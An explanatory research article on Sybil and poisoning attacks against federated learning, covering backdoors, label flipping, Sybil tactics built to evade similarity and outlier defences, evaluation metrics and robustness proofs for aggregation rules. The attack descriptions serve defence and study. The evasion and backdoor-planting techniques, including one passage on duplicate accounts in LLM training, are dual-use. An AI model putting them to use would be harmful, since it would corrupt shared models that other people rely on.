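# Accuracy of Sybil-resistant aggregation rules under varied poisoning attacks

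## Federated learning, Sybil attacks and poisoned updates

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many participants, without any of them handing the data over. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with mobile phones in mind. The best training text for a keyboard that predicts the next word is what people actually type, but that includes passwords, and few people would want all of it stored in a data centre. Each phone therefore trains the model on its own text and sends back only the result of the training. The method also suits hospitals, since privacy rules keep patient records in-house.

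In federated learning, whoever combines the participants' results cannot inspect the data behind them. A participant who trains on false data, or who skips the training and sends made-up numbers, can look much like any other. If joining is easy, that participant can also join many times under different identities.

### One round of training

In each round of training, a central server sends the current model, a long list of numbers, to a random subset of the participants. Each participant adjusts the numbers as in ordinary training, making a few passes over its own examples, and sends back an *update*, which is either the retrained model or its difference from the old one. The server then applies an *aggregation rule*, a function that takes all the updates of the round and returns a single new model for the next round.

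The usual rule is Federated Averaging, or FedAvg, which is a weighted average:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Here $w_{t+1}^{k}$ is the retrained model from participant $k$, $n_k$ is the number of training examples that participant holds, and $n$ is the total number of examples across all $K$ participants in the average. A hospital with 3,000 records gets three times the weight of one with 1,000.

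Averaging the weights of two neural networks can produce a model that performs badly. McMahan and colleagues found this when they averaged two digit-recognition models that had started from different random weights. When both models started from the same weights and trained on separate sets of 600 images, the average performed better than either model. FedAvg meets this condition by sending every participant the same starting model in each round.

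Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* that the server never sees the data, so $n_k$ in the formula is whatever the participant declares. If ten honest hospitals declare 100 records each and an eleventh participant declares 9,000, the eleventh gets 90% of the weight. A server can prevent this by giving every participant equal weight, but then whoever controls the most accounts has the most weight.

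Honest participants' data also differ, because one person's phone reflects that person's habits and not the population's. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (Jimenez-Gutierrez, Falkouskaya and colleagues, 2025) sorts the differences into skewed labels (hospitals specialise in different diseases), skewed features (city phones and country phones photograph different things) and skewed quantity (some devices hold more data). Papers in the field call such data non-IID (not independent and identically distributed) or, more plainly, *heterogeneous*. Heterogeneity makes defence harder, because an odd-looking update may come from an attacker or from an honest participant with odd data.

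### Training without a server

Decentralised learning works without a server. The participants form a network, and each one trains its own copy of the model, sends it to its neighbours, and combines their models with its own. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) gives two reasons for removing the server. It is a bottleneck because it must download every model in every round, and training stops if it goes down.

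In the formula, the sum now runs over a neighbourhood. Gabrielli and Tolomei (2026), in *Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning*, write it as

$$\theta_i^{+} = \sum_{j \in N(i) \cup \{i\}} w_{ij}\,\theta_j$$

where $\theta_j$ is the model of participant $j$, $N(i)$ is the set of $i$'s neighbours and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that $i$ gives to $j$. On a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, their weighting scheme gives each neighbour one third and leaves one third for the participant's own model. A poisoned model therefore enters the models next door with a weight of one third, and a round later its influence reaches the participants two steps away with a weight of one ninth.

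The same formula covers the server case if every participant gives all models equal weight. A poisoned update that gets past the server's rule then reaches all participants in a single round, whichever account sent it. On a sparse network, the attacker's position also matters. Three fake participants are negligible in a network with a thousand honest ones, but an honest participant with four neighbours, three of them fake, combines five models, including its own, and three of the five are hostile. Werthenbach and Pouwelse call the links between fake and honest participants *attack edges*, and the attacker can choose where to put them.

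### The Sybil attack

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) described the underlying problem before federated learning existed. Peer-to-peer systems stored copies of a file on several strangers' machines so that no single hostile machine could destroy it. That protection fails if the strangers are all the same person. Douceur distinguishes entities, the actual machines, from identities, the names they use on the network, and calls forging multiple identities a Sybil attack. In federated learning, a *Sybil* is one of several fake participants that the same attacker controls, and the *Sybil share* is the number of Sybils divided by the number of all participants.

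Douceur argues that without a central authority to vouch for identities, a Sybil attack is always possible except under conditions that no large system meets. Two remote machines can prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one machine could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same moment. An attacker with ten times the resources of the weakest legitimate member can pass ten such tests. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can reuse one machine to pass them under any number of identities. Letting existing members vouch for newcomers does not prevent the attack, because if $q$ members are enough to approve a newcomer, $q$ colluding members can admit as many fakes as they like. If honest members run their tests at uncoordinated times, even a weak attacker can gain extra identities by getting separate groups to vouch for them in turn.

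Federated learning in its original form is highly exposed to Sybil attacks. McMahan and colleagues counted it as a privacy advantage that aggregation does not require the source of an update, so participants could send updates through an anonymising network such as Tor. This anonymity also makes it very hard to count distinct participants. Tertulino and colleagues observe that a hospital consortium with open enrolment cannot tell ten hospitals from one adversary with ten accounts.

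Language models have already been trained with open enrolment. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model of 1.2 billion parameters with contributions from anyone who had an internet connection, and paying for useful updates. One problem it lists is a peer who registers several times and uploads identical work. The remedy assigns each account its own slice of data and checks whether the account's update helps more on that slice than on random data. An owner who does the assigned work for every account would still pass, so the check makes duplicate accounts more work to run but doesn't rule them out, much as Douceur's argument would predict. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger run that keeps a check of this kind, scales the selected updates so that none can dominate by size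 alone, and then averages them.

### A worked example

Reduce the model to a single number. Ten honest participants each send +1, the change that would improve it. An attacker runs $S$ Sybils that each send −1, and the server takes a plain average:

$$\frac{10 \times (+1) + S \times (-1)}{10 + S} = \frac{10 - S}{10 + S}$$

With one Sybil, the average is 0.82. With five, which make up a third of the clients, it is 0.33, so the model still moves in the right direction but at a third of the speed. With ten, it is 0 and learning stops. With more than ten, the model gets worse every round.

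Each of those Sybils sent a value of ordinary size, which makes the attack harder to detect than one that relies on a single large value. The attacker could have cancelled all ten honest participants by sending −10 from one account, but a −10 among +1s is easy to spot, and robust statistical rules such as the median are designed to limit the influence of such outliers.

Heterogeneous data make the attacker's job even easier. Suppose three of the ten honest participants have unusual data and therefore send an update of −1. The honest average is then 0.4, and four Sybils sending −1 are enough to bring the total to zero. Their updates are identical to those of the three honest participants, so a rule that discards every −1 also excludes three honest datasets.

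### What the attacker wants

The attack in the example is *untargeted poisoning*, in which the attacker tries to make the model perform badly in general. In *targeted poisoning*, the attacker tries to cause specific errors without affecting the model's other behavior, partly because a model that otherwise works well attracts less suspicion.

Researchers mostly study two forms of data poisoning. In *label flipping*, the attacker trains on real examples with changed labels. Werthenbach and Pouwelse define it as swapping the labels of all examples in two classes, but one-way versions are also common, such as labelling handwritten 1s as 7s. In a *backdoor* attack, the attacker adds a small pattern to each image and gives all the altered images the same chosen label. The pattern can be as slight as one white pixel in a corner. A model that has learned the backdoor classifies images normally unless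 they contain the pattern.

A targeted attack can leave most of a model's accuracy intact. A digit recogniser that calls every 1 a 7 still gets roughly nine digits in ten right, and one with a backdoor may lose no accuracy on clean images. Targeted and untargeted attacks are harder to distinguish in a task with only two possible answers, such as predicting whether a patient will die in hospital, because swapping the two labels throughout affects every answer the model can give. An attacker can also write the update directly, without using any data, and choose whatever numbers best serve the attack.

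### How Sybils behave

*The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2020) classifies Sybil behaviour by the data the Sybils use, how closely they coordinate, and whether they stay in the system. The classification is useful mainly because each choice challenges a different kind of defence. Besides robust statistical rules, defences include *similarity-based rules*, such as the paper's own FoolsGold, which give less weight to participants whose updates are too similar to one another. Both kinds are *content-based*, meaning that they use only the updates, not information about who sent them.

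Sybils may all train on the same dataset (*clones*), train on different datasets (*act-alikes*), or send synthetic updates based on no data (*clowns*). Clones are easy for a similarity-based rule to detect, but they can be difficult for a robust statistical rule because a tight cluster of near-identical updates may look more central than the scattered honest updates. A robust statistical rule can detect clowns when their synthetic updates are extreme enough to be outliers, while a similarity-based rule will miss them if the attacker makes each update different. Act-alikes with plausible data are harder for both kinds of rule to detect.

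Sybils may act alone (*uncoordinated*), synchronise occasionally (*swarm*) or synchronise in every round (*puppets*). Puppets can make their updates look unrelated. Suppose the attacker wants to push a two-number model by (−1, 0) per Sybil. One puppet sends (−1, +3) and the other sends (−1, −3). The second numbers cancel in the sum, leaving the intended push, but the two updates point in nearly opposite directions, so a similarity-based rule is unlikely to link them. However, both updates are more than three times as long as the plain attack, so a rule that limits outliers may catch them.

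The last distinction is between Sybils that remain in the system (*remainers*) and those that leave and rejoin under new names (*churners*). It makes no difference to rules that treat each round separately, but it matters a great deal to rules that add up each participant's past updates, because a churner's record resets to zero each time it rejoins. Douceur described the same use of successive identities. The server could distrust newcomers, but that would favour attackers who build up a good record first and penalise ordinary volunteers, who also come and go. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports 669 joins and 607 departures in a 40-day open training run with 330 contributor nodes. Fung and colleagues noted that no attack or defence of the time used churn, and they marked many other combinations in their scheme as unexplored.

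The number of Sybils also affects the two kinds of rule in opposite ways. When there is only one attacker, a similarity-based rule has no resemblance between attackers to detect, while a robust statistical rule faces the single outlier it was designed to handle. As more Sybils join, their resemblance gives the similarity-based rule more evidence, but the robust statistical rule gets closer to the point where the Sybils are the majority and the honest participants are the outliers. A defence can therefore look excellent or useless depending on the tactic and number of Sybils the tester chose.

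Werthenbach and Pouwelse nonetheless report that their own rule, SybilWall, was the only one they tested to reach "consistent accuracy over a range of adversarial attack scenarios". Testing such a claim requires keeping the rule and its settings fixed across attacks. Some rules take the expected number of attackers as a setting, but that number is unavailable to a real server, so retuning the rule for each attack would give the defence information it cannot have. The attacker may vary both the tactic and the number of Sybils. The question is whether any one fixed rule keeps the model accurate, and free of the attacker's chosen errors, under every combination of tactic and Sybil count.

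## How consistency under attack is measured

Werthenbach and Pouwelse's claim of "consistent accuracy" for SybilWall leaves open how to measure consistency. Researchers use at least five measures: mean accuracy across the attacks tested, accuracy under the most damaging attack, the gap between the highest and lowest accuracy, the accuracy lost relative to a run without an attack, and how often a rule is among the best. These measures can rank the same rules in opposite orders.

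### An invented comparison

The figures in this example are invented. Rules A, B and C each train a model without an attack and then under three different attacks, with these test accuracies in per cent:

| Rule | No attack | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 88 | 87 | 40 |
| B | 76 | 75 | 74 | 73 |
| C | 90 | 89 | 60 | 80 |

The five measures then come out as follows:

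| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean accuracy under attack | 71.7 | 74.0 | 76.3 |
| Worst-case accuracy | 40 | 73 | 60 |
| Spread between best and worst | 48 | 2 | 29 |
| Largest loss from the rule's own attack-free run | 50 | 3 | 30 |
| Attacks under which it is within 3 points of the best rule | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

C has the best mean and B has the best worst case, so the choice between them depends on how the attacker picks an attack. The mean is the right figure if the attacker picks at random from the tester's list. An attacker who can try the attacks first will pick the most damaging one, which reduces accuracy to 60% under C and 73% under B. The mean also depends on which attacks the tester includes. If the tester adds two mild variants of attack 1 that give the same results as the original, A's mean rises to 78.2, above B's 74.4, although A is still as weak against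 attack 3.

B is steady, but it trails the best rule by 7 to 14 points under every attack and by 14 points when there is no attack. Even if attackers always use the most damaging attack, C has higher expected accuracy than B unless attackers appear in more than about 52% of training runs.

The measured loss depends on the starting point. *ATR-Bench* (2025) compares a model's clean accuracy with its accuracy under attack. B loses only 3 points by that measure, but 17 when compared with the 90% that the other two rules reach without an attack. An attack-free run still helps separate the attacker's damage from the difficulty of the data. In *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) tested the geometric median, a rule that picks the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. They used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs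 in ten classes, with very heterogeneous data and one attacker among 17 participants. Worst-case accuracy was 16%, and it rose to 60% when they shortened the longest updates before applying the rule. That 60% is better than it looks, because plain averaging with no attacker reached only 70% on the same data.

Measures of consistency also need a minimum accuracy. A rule that ignores every update and keeps the untrained model will score about 10% on a ten-class test whatever the attacker does, which is perfectly consistent but useless. Something similar happens in practice. *Towards Understanding Quality Challenges of the Federated Learning for Neural Networks* (2022) found that FedAvg put every CIFAR-10 image in the same class under a sign-flipping attack, in which attackers send reversed updates. Accuracy was 10% even when only a tenth of the participants were malicious.

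The floor must also suit the dataset. Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, trained models to detect network intrusions, and 96% of the traffic in one of their datasets is harmless. A model that labels all of that traffic harmless would be 96% accurate while detecting no intrusions. For such data they rely mainly on balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class so that rare classes count as much as common ones, and on macro-F1, which also weights classes equally.

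### ByzFL's worst-case maximal accuracy

González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025), in *ByzFL*, present a software library for comparing aggregation rules under attack. Its summary score is the *worst-case maximal accuracy*, which Allouah and colleagues had already used. The tester fixes the number of attackers and the heterogeneity of the data, then lists the attacks to try. The library trains a model under each attack, tests it at regular intervals and keeps the highest test accuracy of the run. The score is the lowest of these highs:

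$$\text{score} = \min_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \; \max_{t \in \mathcal{T}} \; \text{acc}(a, t)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the list of attacks, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of moments at which the library tests the model, and $\text{acc}(a,t)$ is the test accuracy at moment $t$ under attack $a$. In the paper's sample configuration, ten honest participants face one to four attackers at three levels of heterogeneity, which gives twelve scores per rule. The library can print these as a grid. Each score covers a single number of attackers, so a reader who wants to know how a rule copes with a varying number has to find the lowest score in the grid.

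Taking the minimum over attacks makes sense because, as Allouah and colleagues point out, the defender cannot know the attack in advance. The maximum over time is harder to justify, because it is based on test-set accuracy and a server in ordinary federated learning has no labelled test set to find the best moment. *Resilient Federated Chain* (2026) also reports the maximum, but describes it as the accuracy of the model one would select if an evaluation dataset were available. Some servers might have one. Shrestha and Joshi (2026), in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, gave their coordinator 1,000 labelled digits for judging updates and kept the test set separate. A defender could also use such a set to choose a model, but would sometimes miss the peak, so the maximum on the test set is an upper limit on the accuracy the defender gets.

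A sample run in EPFL and INRIA's *ByzFL Documentation* shows how a score based on maximum accuracy can overstate a model's final accuracy. Three honest participants and one attacker train a digit recogniser for 1,000 steps. Accuracy is 93.2% at step 300, 85.9% at step 400 and 95.4% at step 500. It peaks at 97.8% at step 900 and ends at 97.3%, so the maximum is only half a point too high. If training had stopped at step 400, the score would have been 93.2%, but the server would have deployed a model with 85.9% accuracy. A run whose accuracy rose early and then fell permanently would still be scored at its early peak.

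*FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure. It averages accuracy over the last ten rounds and does not substitute an earlier peak if a run collapses. It also takes the lowest accuracy across attacks for each *seed*, the number that fixes the random choices in a run, and then averages over seeds, because different attacks may do the most damage on different seeds. On CIFAR-10, the paper's own rule averages 77.7% under the single attack that lowers its average most. The average falls to 73.9% when the worst attack is taken for each seed, as if the attacker could adapt to each run.

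### Accuracy and attack success rate

None of these scores can detect a backdoor if accuracy is the only input. Papers therefore report the *attack success rate* as well, which is the share of targeted test examples on which the model gives the attacker's answer. *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2025) gives both figures for a backdoor that 20% of the participants try to plant. On handwritten digits, FedAvg reached 99% accuracy and a 98% attack success rate. The results on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, in the less heterogeneous of two settings were:

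| Rule | Accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 89% | 83% |
| Trimmed mean | 89% | 43% |
| Geometric median | 89% | 10% |
| Median | 88% | 5% |
| Krum | 89% | 1% |

The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values at each position in the updates and averages the rest. Krum keeps only the update closest to its neighbours. All five rules have nearly the same accuracy, with the median very slightly the lowest. But the attacker gets the answer they want on five out of six targeted pictures with FedAvg, and on one in a hundred with Krum.

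The attack success rate can also mislead on its own. On one of Tusar and Sazid's intrusion datasets, undefended FedAvg had an attack success rate of 33%, while all the defended models were close to 100%. FedAvg's rate was lower only because its model was a weaker classifier and had learned less of everything, including the backdoor. On another of their datasets, the best-defended model was 92% accurate but had an attack success rate of 97%.

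One workable test requires a rule to meet a minimum accuracy and a maximum attack success rate under every attack. If the minimum accuracy is 80% and the maximum attack success rate is 20%, FedAvg and the trimmed mean fail on Fashion-MNIST and the other three rules pass. A model stuck at 10% accuracy also fails, even if the backdoor rarely works.

Averages over participants can be misleading in a similar way. In *Decoding FL Defenses*, Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 50 defence papers and found that only 4% examined how well the model worked for individual participants. Sun and colleagues do report this, and their rule's worst-case accuracy of 73.9% on CIFAR-10 falls to 63.6% for the worst-served tenth of participants.

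### What else changes the verdict

A rule's worst-case accuracy depends on which attacks are tested. Sun and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 include two older rules: FLTrust, which trusts updates that agree with one computed from the server's own clean data, and BOBA, which is meant for participants with skewed labels. Under sign flipping, random noise, enlarged updates and an attack called A Little Is Enough, BOBA's lowest accuracy is 72% and FLTrust's is 55%. The experiment included three more attacks, one of which sends updates opposed to the honest average and reduces BOBA's accuracy to 11%. FLTrust's lowest accuracy across all seven attacks is 44%, so a tester who used only the first four would have wrongly recommended BOBA.

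Adding an attack can lower a worst-case score but never raise it, so scores from different sets of attacks are not comparable. ByzFL's sample configuration lists two attacks, while *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of 17 defences, uses 15. Khan and colleagues found that about 40% of the papers in their survey relied on simple attacks such as random noise or label flipping. The seven attacks Sun and colleagues used are more demanding, but all are untargeted, so their worst-case score does not measure resistance to backdoors.

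*ARFED* (2021) warns that attacks make accuracy oscillate, so the last round may fall on a peak or a trough by chance. It reports the minimum and maximum accuracy over the last ten rounds. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) also argues against relying on a single number from the end of training. Shrestha and Joshi report both the final accuracy and an average over the whole learning curve. In their label-flipping test with moderately heterogeneous data, their own rule beats the trimmed mean by 21 points on final accuracy but by only 8 on the average.

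**Number of seeds**

In the same test, the trimmed mean's final accuracy averaged 77.5% over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 28.3 points, so some runs went well and at least one went very badly. Its average was higher, at 89.4%, on more heterogeneous data, which should be harder, but with so much variation the difference is probably due to the choice of seeds. Five runs are also too few for some statistical tests. A two-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two rules seed by seed, cannot give a p-value below 0.0625 with five pairs, even if one rule wins every time. With six pairs, it can reach 0.031. Tusar and Sazid found a large, significant difference between defences on one dataset with three seeds, but it disappeared when they ran six.

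The results also depend on how the runs are combined. The 2022 study ran each setting ten times and reported the median, which is a sensible way to keep outliers out of a comparison but hides a rule's collapse in three runs out of ten. A worst-case measure should catch such collapses. Sun and colleagues average only the runs that finished and state how many did. On a dataset of handwritten letters and digits, the trimmed mean averaged 25% over three finished runs under one attack, yet its worst-case figure over all the attacks is higher, at 37%, because that figure covers only two runs.

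Some rules, including the trimmed mean, require the server to set an expected number of attackers. The trimmed mean discards that many values at each end and averages the rest. Suppose ten honest participants send +1 and the setting is two. If two attackers send −100, the rule discards both of their values and returns 1. If four attackers do, two of the −100s remain among the ten values left, and the average is −19.2. The four attackers can move the average arbitrarily far from 1 by sending more extreme values.

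Overestimating is safer but has a cost. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, proved that the best achievable guarantee on a rule's error, measured against the spread of the honest updates, grows in proportion to

$$\frac{\hat f}{n - f - \hat f}$$

where $n$ is the number of participants, $f$ the true number of attackers and $\hat f$ the number the rule allows for, with $\hat f$ at least as large as $f$. With 20 participants and two attackers, the fraction is 0.125 if the server allows for exactly two and 0.8 if it allows for eight. The cautious server accepts a bound more than six times as large.

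Many experiments avoid this problem by giving the rule the true number of attackers. Sun and colleagues add four Sybils to ten honest participants in each attacked round and configure their rule for four. The 2022 study calls it unrealistic for Krum to have the number of attackers, but supplies it anyway because earlier work did. In the backdoor results for Fashion-MNIST, the trimmed mean was set to 20% with 20% malicious participants. Shrestha and Joshi set theirs to 10% for the same 20% share of attackers, which may be part of the reason it did so badly in their test. An early release of the *ByzFL Library* has separate settings for the real number of attackers and the number the server is configured to handle, so a tester can vary the first while holding the second fixed. It can also leave out every run in which the two numbers differ.

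## Proofs about how many Sybils a rule can withstand

A proof can cover every possible attack, provided its assumptions hold, while an experiment covers only the attacks that someone thought to run. Most proofs about aggregation rules concern *Byzantine* participants, a term from distributed computing for machines that may send anything and coordinate with one another. Sybils are an easy way to create Byzantine participants, so a limit on how many Byzantine participants a rule can withstand also applies to Sybils.

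### Four rules and one set of numbers

The median and the trimmed mean handle each of the model's numbers separately. Write $x_{i,j}$ for the $j$-th number in participant $i$'s update. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value across the $n$ participants:

$$\text{Median}_j = \text{median}(x_{1,j}, \dots, x_{n,j})$$

For the trimmed mean, let $k$ be the number of values the server discards at each end and $x_{(i),j}$ the $i$-th smallest value:

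$$\text{Trimmed mean}_j = \frac{1}{n-2k} \sum_{i=k+1}^{n-k} x_{(i),j}$$

Krum compares whole updates. It scores each one by its squared distances to its nearest neighbours and returns the single update with the lowest score. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, give the original version, in which $N_i$ contains the $n - \hat f - 2$ updates nearest to $x_i$ and $\hat f$ is the number of attackers the server allows for:

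$$s_i = \sum_{l \in N_i} \lVert x_i - x_l \rVert^2$$

Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores. If $S_m$ is that set,

$$\text{Multi-Krum} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i \in S_m} x_i$$

Suppose five honest participants send 0.5, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, which average 1. The Sybils all send −1, and the server always allows for two attackers.

| Rule | Two Sybils | Six Sybils |
|---|---|---|
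| Plain average | 0.43 | −0.09 |
| Median | 0.9 | −1 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8 | −0.23 |
| Krum | 1.2 | −1 |

With two Sybils, the median is the fourth of seven values. The trimmed mean discards both −1s, but also the honest 1.2 and 1.4. Krum scores each update by summing the squared distances to its three nearest neighbours, which gives 0.17 for the update of 1.2 and 5.86 for each Sybil. The Sybils score higher because each has only one identical neighbour, so its other two neighbours are honest updates. Multi-Krum with $m = 5$ would average the five honest updates and return exactly 1.

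With six Sybils, the middle value is −1. Krum now counts seven neighbours for each value, and five of a Sybil's neighbours are identical to it. A Sybil still scores 5.86, but the best honest score is 8.46, so Krum returns −1. The trimmed mean does worse than the plain average because it discards the top two honest values but only two of the six −1s. Trimming more makes the result even worse. The server can discard at most five of the eleven values from each end, which leaves a single −1.

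If the six Sybils had sent −1,000 instead, the median and Krum would both have returned −1,000. The *breakdown point* of a rule is the fraction of participants an attacker must control to move the rule's output arbitrarily far. A single malicious participant can do this to the plain average. The median withstands malicious participants until they make up half of the total, while a trimmed mean that discards $k$ values at each end withstands only $k$ of them.

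### Why no rule gets past half

No formula can raise the breakdown point above one half. Suppose that five of ten accounts send +1 and the other five send −1. If the +1 accounts are honest and an attacker runs the rest, the right answer is +1. If the −1 accounts are the honest ones, the right answer is −1. The server receives the same ten numbers from the same ten accounts either way, so a fixed rule returns the same result, which must be at least 1 away from the right answer in one of the two cases. If the accounts sent +1,000,000 and −1,000,000 instead, the error would be at least a million.

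When Sybils outnumber honest participants, the attacker can use the same trick. One Sybil for each honest participant plays the opposing group, and the rest send 0 in both cases. Randomizing its rule doesn't help the server, because the odds of each outcome are the same in both cases and the average error is still at least as large in one of them. Watching the accounts over many rounds doesn't help either, since the attacker can make the Sybils behave throughout exactly as honest participants with different data would. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) traces the limit for distributed training to work by Liu, Gupta and Vaidya.

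The argument assumes that the server can judge participants only by their updates and that either group could be the honest one. The honest participants agree perfectly in both cases, so the argument does not depend on messy data. It rules out a guarantee against every Sybil majority, but a rule may still do well against a particular one, such as one that sends random noise, and an experiment can show this.

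### Robustness coefficients

Below half, rules differ in how much error they let through. Allouah and colleagues measure this with a *robustness coefficient* $\kappa$. A rule $F$ has coefficient $\kappa$ against $f$ attackers if, for every set of updates and every group $S$ of $n - f$ participants,

$$\lVert F(x_1, \dots, x_n) - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{\kappa}{|S|} \sum_{i \in S} \lVert x_i - \bar{x}_S \rVert^2$$

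where $\bar{x}_S$ is the average update of the group. If $S$ is the honest group, the left side is the rule's squared error and the right side is $\kappa$ times the variance of the honest updates. The inequality must hold for every group of that size because the server does not know which one is honest.

No rule can have a coefficient below $f/(n-2f)$, and the proof again relabels who is honest. Let $n - f$ participants send 0 and $f$ send 1. If the 1s come from Sybils, the honest updates have no variance, so the rule must return exactly 0. But the Sybils might instead be $f$ of the participants who sent 0. The honest average is then $f/(n-f)$ and the honest variance is $f(n-2f)/(n-f)^2$, while the rule still returns 0. Dividing the squared error by the variance gives

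$$\kappa \ge \frac{f}{n-2f}$$

With ten honest participants and $f$ Sybils, $n$ is $10 + f$ and the floor is $f/(10-f)$. This is 0.25 with two Sybils, 1 with five and 9 with nine. These figures compare squared error with the variance of the honest updates, so the corresponding errors are 0.5, 1 and 3 standard deviations. With ten Sybils the denominator is zero, and no finite coefficient exists.

The floors apply to the worst possible set of updates, so a crude attack can cause less error than the floor. In the example with five honest participants and two Sybils, the floor is 0.67 times the honest variance, but Krum's squared error under a crude attack was 0.43 times that variance.

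Any number larger than a valid $\kappa$ also satisfies the definition, so a poor analysis can make a good rule look bad. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, define an optimal coefficient $\kappa^*$, the highest ratio of squared error to honest variance that any set of updates can produce. This gives each rule a single number for a given $n$ and $f$. The coefficient is hard to calculate, so they bound it from above and below.

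Their main result is the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust at all, although practitioners had long preferred it to Krum. For any $m$ up to $n - f$, the optimal coefficient is at most

$$\frac{n-f}{n-2f} \, \min\left( (\sqrt{2}+1)^2, \; \left( \frac{\sqrt{n-2f} + \sqrt{2f}}{\sqrt{m}} + \frac{f}{m} \right)^2 \right)$$

The second term falls as $m$ grows, so the guarantee is best when Multi-Krum averages $n - f$ updates. That version also has a proven lower bound of $4f/(n-2f)$, four times the general lower bound, when fewer than a third of the participants are malicious.

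The next table applies the proven upper bounds to ten honest participants. The figures for the median and the trimmed mean come from Allouah and colleagues, and those for Krum and Multi-Krum come from Bareilles and colleagues.

| | Two Sybils | Five Sybils | Nine Sybils |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor for any rule | 0.25 | 1 | 9 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.9 | 12 | 540 |
| Median | 6.3 | 16 | 400 |
| Krum | 7.3 | 11.7 | 58 |
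| Multi-Krum, averaging ten updates | 3.7 | 9.7 | 58 |

The trimmed mean has the best guarantee against two Sybils and the worst against nine. It may not be the worst rule against nine, because the bound of 540 may be far above the true coefficient. Bareilles and colleagues leave the optimal coefficients of the median and the trimmed mean as an open problem. The bounds assume that $f$ is known, but on a real server it is not. The bounds for Krum and Multi-Krum apply to a version that counts one more neighbour than the original Krum.

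### Error from heterogeneous data

Training involves many rounds, so a bound on one round's error needs translating. The *gradient* of a participant's loss is the direction in which its error rises fastest. Training moves the model the other way, and the average gradient of the honest participants reaches zero when no small change would help them further. Allouah and colleagues prove that after $T$ rounds the best model the server can pick out satisfies

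$$\lVert \text{average honest gradient} \rVert^2 \le 4 \kappa G^2 + \frac{C}{T}$$

Here $G^2$ is an upper bound on the variance of the gradients across honest participants, and $C$ depends on the starting model and the shape of the loss. The second term vanishes with enough training, but the first remains. If all honest participants hold identical data, $G$ is zero and the error approaches zero under any rule with a finite coefficient. Otherwise some error remains, and no algorithm can guarantee an error below a multiple of $(f/n)\,G^2$.

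This theorem assumes a smooth loss, participation by everyone in every round, and gradients that each honest participant computes on all of its data. It bounds a gradient, which can't be converted into accuracy on test images. It also assumes that the variance between honest participants' gradients is at most $G^2$ for every possible model. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Distributed Learning* that this fails even for fitting a straight line by least squares. Two participants with one data point each can have gradients of $\theta$ and 0, where $\theta$ is the model's single number. The variance is then $\theta^2/4$, which grows without limit as $\theta$ grows.

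They therefore let the variance grow with the average gradient, up to $G^2 + B^2 \lVert \text{average honest gradient} \rVert^2$. Under this more realistic assumption the breakdown point itself falls:

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2 + B^2}$$

The limit is still one half if $B$ is 0, but it falls to one third if $B$ is 1, so ten honest participants can withstand at most four Sybils instead of nine. The proof uses three groups. Two groups of $f$ participants pull towards different models, and either group could be the Sybils. The remaining $n - 2f$ participants are honest in both cases, but their losses are so flat that they have little influence on the model. The outcome therefore depends mostly on two groups of equal size, even when a large majority of participants are honest. The losses in this construction are bowl-shaped with a single minimum, unlike those of neural networks, but a guarantee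 for all smooth losses would have to cover them too.

When honest participants hold different data, a robust statistical rule can fail even without an attacker. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives the example of an odd number of honest participants, about half of whom send +1 and the rest −1. The true average is close to 0, but the median and Krum must return either +1 or −1. In the paper's experiment, 20 honest participants trained a digit recogniser. Some digits were much rarer than others, and different participants held different digits. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9% and the median 80.4%. Krum and the median had fitted the model to the two or three most common digits and treated the others as outliers.

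An attacker can exploit this with the *mimic* attack, in which every Sybil copies the update of one honest participant, giving that participant's data too much weight. With five copies among 25 participants and heterogeneous data, Karimireddy and colleagues measured 92.7% accuracy for plain averaging, 64.3% for the median and 37.3% for Krum. A similarity-based rule would detect the copies but penalise the honest original along with them.

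One remedy is to blend the updates before applying the rule. *Fixing by Mixing* does this with nearest neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of the $n - f$ updates closest to it. Allouah and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits with very heterogeneous data, four attackers among 17 participants and five attacks. Worst-case maximal accuracy rose from 10% to 70% for Krum, from 19% to 75% for the median and from 27% to 79% for the trimmed mean. They also proved that mixing turns a coefficient $\kappa$ into at most $8f(\kappa + 1)/(n-f)$, which clearly improves Krum's guarantee when attackers are very rare. With four attackers in 17, however, Krum's guarantee is weaker with mixing than without it, with a coefficient of about 24 rather than 9, so the evidence for mixing at that share comes from the experiment.
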